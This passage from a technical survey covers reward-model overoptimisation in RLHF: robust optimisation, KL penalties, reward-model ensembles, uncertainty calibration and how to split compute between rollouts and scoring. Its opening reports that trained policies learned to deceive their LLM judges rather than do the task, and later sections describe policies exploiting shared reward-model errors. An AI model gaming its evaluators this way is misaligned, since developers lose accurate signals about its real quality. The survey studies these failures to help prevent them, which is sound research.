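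With the reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising too, but Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that the policies had learned to deceive the judges instead of doing the task. The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that was not used in the training. When GPT-4.1 judged a public benchmark, it rated one such policy's creative writing above the baseline's about 90% of the time.

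Testing the judges before training would not have revealed this difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, a 14-billion-parameter judge with written criteria but no reasoning scored 89.7, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Yet training against the first judge lowered the policy's scores from gpt-oss-120b, while training against the second raised them. Such tests use responses already written by other models, but training pushes the policy toward responses that its judge gets wrong. Checking the policy with a second judge helps only where the two judges make different mistakes. The reasoning judges were trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, which may be why they shared its mistakes. When Liu and colleagues left out that step, gpt-oss-120b's scores did reflect the policy's decline.

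## What does robust optimisation recommend when rewards are uncertain?

Robust optimisation is the branch of mathematics concerned with planning for the worst case within stated limits. When training leads a policy to exploit persistent errors in its scores, robust optimisation recommends lowering each score according to how uncertain it is. This reduces overoptimisation when the available reward models make different mistakes. It doesn't help with mistakes they all share, and it does harm when the apparent uncertainty comes only from noise that is redrawn each time a score is computed.

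### The worst reward in a set

Ordinary training maximises the average of one estimated reward, r̂. Robust training starts from a set R of rewards that could be the true one, and solves

max over policies π of ( min over rewards r in R of E_π[r] )

where E_π is an average over the policy's responses. It is as if an opponent saw the policy and then picked the least favourable reward in R.

The solution depends on the shape of R. If each score can be off by up to w(y), whatever the other errors are, the opponent subtracts the full w(y) everywhere. The policy should then produce the response with the highest lower bound, r̂(y) − w(y). Suppose instead that the errors share a budget, so that their squares add up to at most α². The opponent then puts most of the error on the responses the policy produces most often, and the worst-case reward is

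E_π[r̂] − α · ‖π‖

where ‖π‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. Take two responses with estimated rewards of 1 and 0.8, and let α be 0.5. A policy that always gives the first response gets 0.5 in the worst case. A policy that gives it 65% of the time gets 0.56, which is the best possible.

This second formula is ordinary training with a penalty on the policy's probabilities. In *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) prove that for other sets of possible rewards around an estimate, worst-case training is also always equivalent to training on the estimate minus a penalty, which is the largest loss that an error in the set can cause. In a five-by-five maze where both the rewards and the effects of actions were uncertain, evaluating one policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with an explicit search for the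 worst case. For a language model, only the rewards are uncertain, since adding a token to a text has a known effect.

A shared budget for individual responses suits language models badly. If a policy spreads its probability evenly over a million wordings, ‖π‖ is 0.001 and the penalty almost vanishes. Since the errors that training exploits follow shared features, a better set would let the judge misprice a feature by up to w. If the reference model fixes the feature's normal frequency, the penalty becomes

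w · | share of the policy's responses with the feature − share in the reference model |

In the earlier example, a judge added 0.2 for a confident tone. With w = 0.2, this penalty exactly offsets the bonus, so the reward no longer pushes the policy towards a more confident tone. But the developer has to name the feature in advance.

### What the KL penalty insures against

The KL penalty also corresponds to a set of possible rewards. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which one. Let Δ(y) be the amount by which the estimated reward of y exceeds the true one. Expected reward minus β times the KL divergence equals the worst-case reward over all errors that satisfy

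E_ref[ exp(Δ(y) / β) ] ≤ 1

where E_ref is an average over the reference model's responses. The worst error in this set is

Δ(y) = β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

so the penalty insures a response more heavily the more the policy has raised its probability.

The confident judge shows a limit of this guarantee. Confident responses made up 30% of the reference model's output, and with β = 0.1 the bonus of 0.2 raised their share to 76%. Suppose every response is truly worth 0. The worst error in the set overestimates confident responses by 0.093 and underestimates plain ones by 0.107, which would make both worth 0.107. The penalised objective is also 0.107, and the theorem guarantees the policy at least that much reward for every error in the set. Yet the policy's true reward is 0. The guarantee doesn't apply because the set includes an overestimate only if underestimates elsewhere balance it, and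 the judge overestimated confident responses by 0.2 without underestimating plain ones.

For an error e outside the set, the same inequality gives a guarantee that is lower by β · log E_ref[exp(e/β)]. In the example, this lowers the guarantee by 0.107, to exactly 0. When the errors have heavy tails, the expectation is infinite and no guarantee remains. This agrees with the result of Kwa and colleagues that a KL penalty gives no protection in that case.

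The more practical limitation is that the KL penalty ignores how reliable a score is. If the policy makes two responses twice as likely as they are under the reference model, the penalty deducts β · log 2 from the score of each, even when five reward models agree about one response and disagree about the other. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that a developer wants the policy to move away from the reference model wherever an improvement is certain. A KL penalty discourages that move as strongly as an equally large one whose benefit is uncertain.

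A proof that a training method is robust may cover only some errors in the reward, and which errors it covers can depend on a constant that doesn't affect training. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, study training with a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the policy's actions, and prove that the objective equals the worst-case reward over a certain set. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, that set contains only rewards at least as high as the original, so the guarantee doesn't cover cases where the original reward is too high. They replace the entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards a uniform policy, which changes the objective only by a constant and leaves the best policy unchanged. With this penalty, the set also includes lower rewards for some actions.

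Derman and colleagues describe the KL penalty's set of rewards differently, using intervals that depend on the policy's own probabilities, so nobody could specify the set before training. Conversely, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of rewards, entropy-regularised training on some single reward produces the robust policy. But that reward is the logarithm of the robust policy's probabilities, so finding it requires solving the robust problem first.

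### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

A penalty that depends on reliability requires an estimate of reliability, and the usual source is the disagreement within a reward ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the members' scores:

- The mean of the scores, which one large overestimate can still raise.
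- The minimum, which resists an overestimate as long as at least one member doesn't make it.
- The mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose five reward models give response A scores of 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72, and response B scores of 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. B has the higher mean (0.80 against 0.70), but A has the higher minimum (0.68 against 0.20). With the variance penalty, A scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.9.

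*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives all three rules from one principle. Let p be a probability distribution for the true reward of a response, such as one that gives each of the five scores a probability of one fifth. An opponent may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but has to pay β · KL(Q‖p) for the change. The pessimistic reward is

min over Q of ( E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q‖p) )

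Setting the derivative to zero shows that the opponent does best with

Q(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / C, where C = E_p[exp(−r/β)]

which is p reweighted towards low rewards. Taking logarithms gives log(Q/p) = −r/β − log C, and so β · KL(Q‖p) = −E_Q[r] − β · log C. When this is added to E_Q[r], the two averages cancel, and what remains is

r_pess = −β · log E_p[ exp(−r/β) ]

If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(−r/β) is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the formula becomes

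r_pess = μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). When β is very large, the opponent can't afford to change p, and the pessimistic reward approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, changing p costs almost nothing, the opponent moves all the probability to the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. For response B, with a mean of 0.80 and a minimum of 0.20, the formulas give:

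| β | Exact formula | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 0.04 | 0.26 | −0.64 |

At β = 0.04 the normal approximation gives a value far below the lowest of the five scores, which is impossible for any reweighting of those scores. The paper still recommends the approximation as a default for small ensembles, because the shape of p beyond its mean and variance is hard to estimate from a few members. That advice is sound only if β is not too small compared with the spread of the scores.

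The β in this derivation determines how heavily the opponent is penalised for its changes, and the paper sets it equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty for simplicity. A better reason for this choice is that the formula then subtracts exactly the σ²/(2β) that a policy gains from uncertain responses if it can learn their persistent errors. In the previous section's example, with σ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, this gain gave the unfamiliar one of two equally good families 88% of the probability. Subtracting it gives each family 50%. The formula is undefined in training runs that set β to zero, so the developer has to choose λ some other way.

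### Optimism, pessimism and neither

Reversing both signs gives the optimistic counterpart, which is the previous section's formula for what an uncertain reward is worth to a policy that can learn its errors:

r_opt = β · log E_p[ exp(r/β) ]

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* treats exp(r/β) as the probability that a response counts as a success and averages that probability over the uncertain reward.

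Optimism makes sense while developers are still collecting human judgements. Labelling a response with an uncertain score gives them the most information, and the new label corrects the score if it was too high. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, lists several that add a bonus for uncertainty to encourage exploration. Pessimism suits a reward model that stays fixed while the policy trains against it, because no new labels correct its overestimates.

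A developer who has an accurate p and wants only the highest expected quality needs neither. Expected reward is linear in r, so averaging over p leaves only the mean, μ. If p accounts for what the developer knew before scoring, this mean is the shrunken estimate that Smith and Winkler recommend to correct for the optimiser's curse. Pessimism therefore needs a further justification, either that a loss matters more than an equal gain or that p is unreliable. The second is easy to defend for reward models, because training moves the policy towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

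### Sampling error in the remedy

Estimates of uncertainty are themselves uncertain. The table assumes that each member of the ensemble has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ:

| Members | Average distance of the minimum below the mean | Relative error of the estimated variance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ | 100% |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 71% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 47% |
| 25 | 1.97σ | 29% |

The minimum becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble grows, even though no member has become less reliable. It is also noisier than the mean. With five members, its standard deviation is 0.67σ, compared with 0.45σ for the mean, so it ranks responses less accurately even when σ is the same for every response.

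The relative error in the estimated variance is √(2/(K − 1)) for an ensemble of K members, so reducing it to 10% would take 201 members. With five members, about one response in twenty has an estimated variance below 18% of the true variance and escapes most of the penalty. All five members overrate one response in 32, so even their minimum is too high. These errors persist because the members are fixed, and the policy can learn to exploit the errors that follow shared features.

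A different problem arises when the spread comes from resampled noise. In the earlier example of a plain and a confusing response, both worth 6 points, the judge's scores had standard deviations of 0.3 and 1. The minimum of five calls averages 5.65 for the plain response and 4.84 for the confusing one, so the policy learns to avoid responses that are hard to score. More calls make this worse, and with ten the gap widens from 0.81 to 1.08 points. A developer who prefers clear responses can add clarity to the judge's criteria, which would also penalise unclear responses that get consistent scores.

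When one judge is called m times, the relevant uncertainty is the variance of the mean score, σ²/m, which approaches zero as m grows. The spread between different reward models is informative because it reflects errors that repeated calls would not remove. In practice, measured disagreement often includes both repeat noise and these errors. In Sunkavalli's audit of essay scoring, the judges' deviations on particular essays had a variance of 3,471, and their repeat noise had a variance of 1,877. If a developer calls several judges once each and removes their average offsets, the remaining disagreement has a variance of 5,348, and a penalty based on that variance is 54% too large. Averaging four calls per judge reduces the excess to 14%.

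### Five reward models in place of one

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a setup modelled on Gao and colleagues' setup. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the true reward and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some runs, they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between human raters. Each ensemble had five smaller reward models that were trained on the same data and differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples.

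Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models, used to choose the best of up to 12,500 responses, raised the final true reward over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Scoring responses by the ensemble's minimum reward or with a variance penalty led to no overoptimisation, but scoring them by the mean did lead to it when the labels were noisy.

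Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced it but didn't prevent it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing true reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 and lost a good deal of performance. With noisy labels, the variance within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the mean reward, but only by about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving towards responses that some members overrated, which may be why the pessimistic rules helped.

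That λ is far from the theoretical value of 1/(2β), which is 50 when the KL coefficient β is 0.01. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values worked about equally well, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* suggests that a freely tuned λ may compensate for poor uncertainty estimates. Another explanation is that the formula assumes the policy can learn every response's individual error. Real policies can't, so they gain less from uncertainty and need a smaller penalty.

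### Errors that all members share

An ensemble can detect an overestimate only if some member doesn't make it. Eisenstein and colleagues examined how much reward models differ from one another. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 models from scratch, varying only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times per task. This gave 25 reward models for each combination of task and size.

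The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 new responses, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the tasks. Models from the same pretraining run shared many errors and gave too high a score to the responses the others chose. Reinforcement learning then reduced the agreement between models, most of all when the KL penalty was weak.

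Ensembles from different pretraining runs generalised better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single reward model. Neither kind of ensemble stopped the policy from exploiting errors that all members shared. Summarisers rewarded for factual accuracy became too brief, those rewarded for summary quality became too wordy, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. In such cases all five scores are high and close together, so the variance penalty is small and the minimum score is close to the mean.

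This conclusion is less favourable than that of Coste and colleagues, partly because the setups differed. Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgements and inspected the responses. When a reward model is used as the ground truth instead, any bias towards long or formulaic answers that it shares with the ensemble counts as quality rather than error.

The minimum did worse than the other rules that Eisenstein and colleagues tried, which fits its larger random variation. Reward models learn from comparisons, which determine only differences between scores, so all of an ensemble member's scores for a prompt can be shifted by any constant. If one member's scores for a prompt are all 2 points lower than the others', the minimum always comes from that member, and the ensemble is reduced to one model. To use the minimum, Eisenstein and colleagues therefore had to add a training term that pulls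 the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

### Ten reward heads and a weighted KL penalty

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, tried a different form of caution. They put the uncertainty into the KL penalty, so that moving away from the reference model costs more where the reward is uncertain. The policy maximises the estimated reward subject to

E_π[ σ²(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ] ≤ ε

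where σ²(y) is the variance of the reward estimates for y. They prove, for a simplified version with independent normal errors, that the resulting policy is no more likely to be worse than the reference model than one trained without the weights.

The paper's formula for the best policy, π_ref(y) · exp( r̂(y) / (βσ²(y)) ) up to normalisation, can't be right in general, because adding the same number to every reward changes this policy but leaves the problem unchanged. Requiring the probabilities to add up to one replaces r̂ with r̂ − c, where this requirement determines the constant c. In the corrected solution, a response with an extremely uncertain score ends up with about 37% of its reference probability, whatever the score is. The method therefore makes the policy less responsive to doubtful scores, both high and low, instead of simply lowering them.

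The uncertainty estimates came from ten identically trained reward models, each a linear output layer, or head, on the same frozen 2-billion-parameter model. In each of four sets of benchmark responses, the variance between the ten scores for the same response averaged more than 4. Constant offsets between the heads could account for part of this, but the difference in score between the preferred and the rejected response also varied from head to head. With the model frozen, ten heads trained to completion on the same data should be nearly identical, so most of the disagreement must come from random starting weights and incomplete training. The disagreement still carries some information, because the random weights persist longest where the data provide little evidence, but it can't reveal errors that all ten heads inherit from the frozen model.

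In the training experiment, GPT-2 continued the openings of film reviews by at most ten tokens. Forty policies trained with the weighted penalty and another set with ordinary PPO, and the researchers tuned the coefficients so that both sets ended equally far from the reference model. A reward model with 8 billion parameters then judged the results:

| | Mean reward | Variance between measurements |
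|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Weighted penalty | 0.22 | 0.012 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.34 | 0.06 |

The weighted penalty cut the variance to a fifth, but it also cut the average improvement from 0.15 to 0.03. Whether it lowered the risk depends on how risk is defined. If the rewards are roughly normal across policies, 39% of the cautious policies would be worse than untrained GPT-2, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones, which is the opposite of the theorem's guarantee. But very bad results would be less common among the cautious policies. By the same calculation, 2% of them would have a reward below zero, compared with 8% of the ordinary ones.

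### Calibrating the uncertainty

The accuracy of the uncertainty estimate σ limits how well a pessimistic reward works. *RewardUQ* compares ensembles with Bayesian methods, which derive the uncertainty of a single reward model from how tightly the data constrain its parameters. Each method gives a response a score and an interval around it. The framework uses the intervals of two responses to calculate a lower and an upper bound on the probability that people prefer the first. The bounds are calibrated if the actual frequency of that preference lies between them.

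Very wide intervals pass this test trivially, so *RewardUQ* also counts confident predictions, those in which the two intervals don't overlap. With a for the share of comparisons that a method predicts correctly, its ranking score is

(confident and correct) / (a + 0.2 · (1 − a)) − (confident and wrong) / ((1 − a) + 0.2 · a)

Suppose a method is right 70% of the time. If its intervals are so wide that it is never confident, it scores 0. If they are so narrow that it is always confident, it scores 0.24. If it is confident in half of its correct predictions and a tenth of its wrong ones, it scores 0.39.

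In the experiments, the size of the reward model and the model it started from mattered most. Most earlier studies started from general pretrained models, and *RewardUQ* concludes that they would have done better with models already tuned for scoring. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore gain more from a better starting model than from a more elaborate estimate of uncertainty.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* notes that ordinary preference data record only which response won, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference produce the same label. It recommends recording how confident the raters were and training with the Brier score, the squared error of a predicted probability. The paper reports no training runs, so it doesn't test this advice. Even good calibration on existing comparisons might not last, since Eisenstein and colleagues saw equally accurate reward models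 diverge as the policy changed.

### Does pessimism discard good unusual responses?

Reward models disagree most about responses unlike their training data, and some of these responses are better than any in that data. A rule that lowers uncertain scores will suppress original proofs and new styles along with reward exploits. The small improvement that Banerjee and Gopalan measured is consistent with this worry.

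How much a pessimistic penalty loses depends on whether the policy could have exploited the uncertainty. Suppose the unfamiliar family of responses is truly better by 0.4, again with σ = 0.5 and β = 0.25. Exact scores would give it 83% of the probability. If the policy can learn the individual errors, training on the raw scores gives it 97%, and the penalty brings it back to 83%. If the errors depend on exact wording and average out over rollouts, training on the raw scores already gives 83%, so the penalty is unnecessary and lowers it to 40%. The paraphrase test from the previous section can show how much of the error averages out in this way.

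The main reply to the objection is that a strong KL penalty, the usual alternative, is worse for unusual responses. It holds back every response that the reference model rarely produces, including those on which all the reward models agree. In the PPO experiments of Coste and colleagues, pessimism allowed a KL coefficient one twentieth as large, and the minimum and the variance penalty matched or beat the average single reward model at every coefficient tested. The reply is weaker for responses that are both excellent and hard to score. Pessimism still penalises these until someone reduces the uncertainty, for example by collecting more human labels or using a stronger judge.

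## How should a compute budget be divided between generating and scoring responses?

Scoring a response again, calling a stronger judge and collecting human labels all make rewards more certain, but they use resources that could have generated more responses. For an update that is linear in the reward, the best number of scores per response depends on how noisy one score is and on how much compute it takes to generate a response compared with scoring it. The best number is often between one and six. No division of the budget removes the errors that a judge makes on whole classes of responses, so a developer needs to check for those before scaling up.

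### A rule for the number of reward samples

Let V again be the variance of the noise-free scores among rollouts for one prompt, and σ² the noise variance of one reward sample. Each rollout costs g to generate and use in the update, and each reward sample costs c. With m samples per rollout, a budget B pays for B/(g + mc) rollouts. The variance of the gradient estimate is proportional to V + σ²/m divided by the number of rollouts, so the quantity to minimise is

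(V + σ²/m) · (g + mc) = Vg + σ²c + Vcm + σ²g/m

Only the last two terms depend on m. Setting the derivative Vc − σ²g/m² to zero gives

m = √( (σ²/V) · (g/c) )

Since m must be a whole number, it is more practical to compare m samples with m + 1. The extra sample is worthwhile exactly when (σ²/V) · (g/c) is greater than m(m + 1). This product must therefore be above 2 to justify a second sample, above 6 for a third, and above 12 for a fourth.

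Survey statisticians have long used this rule to decide how many people to interview in each village they visit. *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025), a set of lecture notes, gives the version for clusters of limited size. In one example, where visiting a cluster costs 10 and sampling one member costs 1, the best number of members per cluster is 1.8 when the clusters differ greatly and 17.4 when they differ little. When scoring a language model's responses, each response is a cluster and each reward sample is a member.

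In Yagubyan's data on two small judges, σ²/V was about 0.8. The table lists the product to be minimised for that ratio and for a ratio of 4, which is more likely when a policy's rollouts resemble one another. It uses V = 1 and g = 8.

| σ²/V | Cost of a score | 1 sample | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 13.9 | 15.9 | 20.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 45.0 | 30.0 | 25.7 | 23.3 | 25.9 |
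| 0.8 | 8 | 28.8 | 33.6 | 40.5 | 63.5 | 103.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 80.0 | 72.0 | 74.7 | 93.3 | 130.9 |

When scoring takes an eighth as much compute as generating a response, the best choice is two or three samples at the lower noise ratio and about six at the higher one. When scoring takes as much compute as generating, one or two samples are enough. Rough estimates of the ratios will do, because the product changes little near its minimum. In the first row, two, three and four samples give products within 4% of one another.

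### Why eleven trials are too many for training

Yagubyan recommends far more repetition. A majority vote needed eleven calls on average to match the majority of 50 calls 95% of the time. The more stable questions needed only three. On the less stable ones, fifteen calls matched it only 90% of the time, and even 50 were not always enough for 95%.

That advice suits benchmarks and model release decisions, where each verdict matters by itself. In training, no single score has to be right, because independent errors cancel over thousands of rollouts. In the first row of the table, with a budget of 1,900, scoring 100 rollouts eleven times each gives a gradient with 46% higher variance than scoring 190 rollouts twice each. The 95% also refers to agreement with the judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong.

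### What to include in the costs

The quantity g includes all the compute that one more rollout adds. In *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) timed the parts of a training step on one GPU. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, sampling the rollouts took 2,781 seconds, and computing their probabilities and updating the policy took another 892. The total time per rollout was therefore about 1.3 times the sampling time. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the ratio was about 1.7.

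The first score of a response can also cost more than later ones. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) averages eight judge outputs requested in a single call. If the provider charges only once for reading the response, the reading cost is part of g, not c. For example, if a judge cost of 1 consists of 0.6 for reading and 0.4 for writing the verdict, then in the first row of the table g becomes 8.6, c becomes 0.4, and the best number of samples rises from three to four.

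### Where the rule fails

The rule assumes that noise adds variance but no bias, which isn't true of standard GRPO. The bias from dividing by the standard deviation shrinks roughly as 1/m, and more rollouts don't remove it.

Financial risk managers face the same problem in nested simulation. They simulate n market scenarios, estimate a portfolio's value in each from m simulated outcomes, and then apply a nonlinear function, such as one that counts large losses. The squared error has the form a/n + b²/m², where a and b are constants. If the budget Γ limits the product nm, the error is smallest when m grows as Γ^(1/3) and n as Γ^(2/3), a result that *Sample Recycling for Nested Simulation with Application in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (2022) credits to Gordy and Juneja (2010). If the budget grows eightfold, the best m doubles and the best n quadruples. In the linear case, the best m doesn't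 depend on the budget. A developer planning a large run with a noisy judge therefore has a further reason to drop the division by the standard deviation.

*Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* (2023) describes an exception. If a portfolio's value changes smoothly from one scenario to the next, a constant number of samples per scenario is enough, because fitting a curve through all the scenarios averages out the noise. Training a reward model on one noisy judge score per response works similarly, although the reward model has persistent errors of its own.

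Repeated calls may also share part of their error. If the errors of two calls on the same response have correlation ρ, the noise variance of their mean is

σ² · ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/m )

which never falls below ρσ². That floor acts like additional variance between responses, so the rule becomes

m = √( (1 − ρ)σ² / (V + ρσ²) · (g/c) )

When σ²/V = 4 and g/c = 8, raising ρ from 0 to 0.3 lowers the best number of samples from six to three. Persistent errors that depend on a response's exact wording add to the error that more samples can't remove.

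Calling several different judges can reduce the error that remains when one judge is called repeatedly, provided they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) separates the effect of repeated sampling from that of using different judges. One kind of jury samples a single judge several times at temperature 0.7, and the other combines different judges at temperature 0.1. But different judges often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 mistakes that a decision model, a cheaper alternative to a language-model judge, had made with high confidence. Language-model judges repeated the mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with 120.7 expected from a baseline. The paper suggests that in these cases the wording of the criterion points clearly to one answer and the reference label gives another. If so, some of the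 "mistakes" may be errors in the labels, and adding judges would not show which ones.

The rule fails most seriously when the judge's error is persistent and depends on features of the response. V is the variance of the judge's average scores, so it includes differences caused by the judge's biases. A judge that strongly prefers long answers has a large V and looks precise. The rule then gives the least compute-intensive way to follow that judge, including its preference for length.

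### A pilot before the main run

A small pilot can estimate σ² and V. The current policy writes eight responses to each of 30 training prompts, and the judge scores each response four times, which takes 960 judge calls. The variance among a response's four scores, averaged over all responses, estimates σ². The variance among a prompt's eight mean scores, averaged over all prompts, estimates V + σ²/4, so subtracting σ²/4 gives an estimate of V. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) studies this estimation problem and its bias correction. It also finds that the best number of inner samples for the estimate (here, scores per response) depends on the share of variance between the outer cases (here, the responses).

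Suppose the scores of a single rollout have a variance of 0.36 and the mean scores within a prompt have a variance of 0.20. Then V is 0.20 − 0.09 = 0.11, and σ²/V is 3.3. With g/c = 8, five samples are best. Without the subtraction, the ratio would be 1.8 and four would appear best. If the scores are roughly normal, the standard errors are about 5% for σ² and about 18% for V, which is accurate enough for such a shallow minimum.

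The rollouts have to come from the current policy, because benchmark responses usually differ more from one another. V tends to shrink as the policy improves and its answers become more alike, so the best m can rise during training. Repeating the pilot once or twice in a long run takes little compute.

Estimating persistent error requires a small set of trusted scores. People, or a much stronger judge with access to reference answers, could score four rollouts for each of 25 prompts. The developer subtracts each trusted score from the judge's mean score for that rollout, then subtracts the prompt's average difference, because an offset shared by all of a prompt's rollouts cancels in the update. The remaining differences consist of persistent error and leftover noise in the two scores.

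The next step is to check whether these differences correlate with length, headings, a confident tone or other features. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 points and half of the 100 responses have a feature, the estimated bonus for that feature has a standard error of about 0.12, which is small enough to detect a bonus of about a quarter of a point. This check will miss bonuses for features that nobody thought to test or that don't yet appear in the policy's responses.

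Training favours responses with high scores, so the trusted set should include some that the judge rated best in their group of 16. If these keep their lead over the group when the judge scores them again but lose most of it in the trusted scores, the judge overrates the responses that training will select. Scoring paraphrases, as described earlier, then shows how much of the error depends on wording.

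The results lead to different decisions:

| Result of the pilot | What to spend more on |
|---|---|
| (σ²/V) · (g/c) is above m(m + 1) | Reward samples |
| The product is lower, and scores differ in most groups | Rollouts, either in larger groups or for more prompts |
| Scores hardly differ in many groups | Other prompts, or larger groups if good responses are rare |
| Persistent errors change when the wording changes | Rollouts, or scores of paraphrases |
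| Persistent errors follow a feature of the responses | A better judge or better criteria |

The last result overrides the others, because every other purchase would teach the policy the bias more efficiently.

A better judge can also be worth its extra compute without any such bias. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 and a rollout takes 8 units of compute. A weaker judge takes 1 unit per call, with a noise variance of 0.8 and wording-dependent errors with a variance of 1. A better judge takes 4 units, with variances of 0.4 and 0.2. The weaker judge does best with two samples per rollout, where variance times compute is (1 + 1 + 0.4) · 10 = 24. One call to the better judge gives (1 + 0.2 + 0.4) · 12 = 19.2, so it reaches the same precision with a fifth less compute.

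### More prompts or larger groups

A similar calculation applies to the number of rollouts per prompt. Let U be the variance of the true gradient from one prompt to the next, and let S/(n − 1) be the variance that remains with n rollouts under RLOO. A prompt costs nothing beyond its rollouts. For a fixed total number of rollouts, the variance is smallest at

n = 1 + √(S/U)

Noisy rewards raise S and so favour larger groups. But the formula gives the same group size for every budget, and experiments contradict that.

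*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie et al., 2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to train three base models with correct binary rewards. In the main experiments, the best group size (the number of rollouts per prompt) grew with the compute budget and then levelled off. With 32 prompts per step, it reached 512 on problems that the initial model solved 30% to 60% of the time, and a lower number on problems that the model almost never solved. The number of prompts per step mattered less. On the easier problems, validation reward varied by 9.2% across group sizes and by 1.9% across numbers of prompts. On the harder ones, it varied by 3.1% and 2.2%.

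One explanation for the benefit of large groups is that they reduce interference between prompts. All prompts share the model's parameters, so an update that helps with one problem can undo progress on another, and larger groups led to more even progress. A formula for the variance of a single step doesn't account for this interference. One recommendation is to choose the group size for the budget, use the smallest number of prompts that keeps training stable, and use the rest of the budget for more steps. Small datasets call for smaller groups. With only 500 training problems, groups of 512 led to overfitting, and 256 was the largest size that helped.

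### Can more rollouts make up for a poor verifier?

Those experiments had no noise in the rewards. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, the GSM8K study in which extra rollouts did not close the accuracy gap, varied both. It trained two small Qwen2.5 models with 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per prompt and flipped verdicts independently, at rates from 0 to 50% for each type of error. That made 108 settings per model, with one training run each. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the fitted equation is

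accuracy = 0.508 + 0.0344 · log₂ r + 0.565x + 0.577z − 0.936x² − 1.052z² − 1.978xz

where r is the number of rollouts, x the false-positive rate and z the false-negative rate. The equation explains 78% of the variation, after adjustment for its number of terms.

In the equation, each doubling of the rollouts adds 3.4 points whatever the error rates, because no term combines rollouts with errors. The constant gap between clean and noisy verdicts as rollouts increase is therefore an assumption of the equation, and evidence for it has to come from the individual runs.

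The equation also barely supports the paper's claim that false negatives do more harm. The terms with x and z nearly equal 0.57(x + z) − 0.99(x + z)², so the predicted accuracy depends almost entirely on x + z, which is 1 − J. At an error rate of 30%, predicted accuracy is only 0.7 points lower if all errors are false negatives than if all are false positives. The equation also oddly predicts that 20% false negatives alone would raise accuracy by 7 points over perfect verdicts. Accuracy probably stays nearly flat until J becomes small and then collapses, and a quadratic curve can fit that shape only by rising in the middle.

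More rollouts help partly by making training more stable in its later stages. When the study used each run's best checkpoint instead of its last, the gain per doubling fell from 3.4 to 2.1 points for the larger model and from 6.2 to 3.2 for the smaller one.

In some cases in the paper's appendix, extra rollouts did compensate for noisy verdicts. With both error rates at 30%, the larger model did better with 64 rollouts than with 4 rollouts and perfect verdicts, and the smaller model did so even at 40%. The result at 30% agrees with the precision argument. At that error rate, J is 0.4, and a prompt with 50% accuracy needs about six times as many rollouts for the same relative precision, so sixteen times as many should be more than enough. But four rollouts is a weak baseline, so beating it doesn't show that a noisy verifier can match a perfect one at its best.

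The study didn't test repeated verdicts, which would probably have required less compute. At 30% errors and 50% accuracy, the noise variance is 0.21 and V is 0.04, a ratio of more than 5. If a rollout takes eight times as much compute as a verdict, averaging six verdicts per rollout gives the same precision as using one, with less than half the total compute. This works only if the errors change from call to call, as the injected flips would have done but a real answer checker's mistakes usually don't.

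### Giving some prompts and responses more than others

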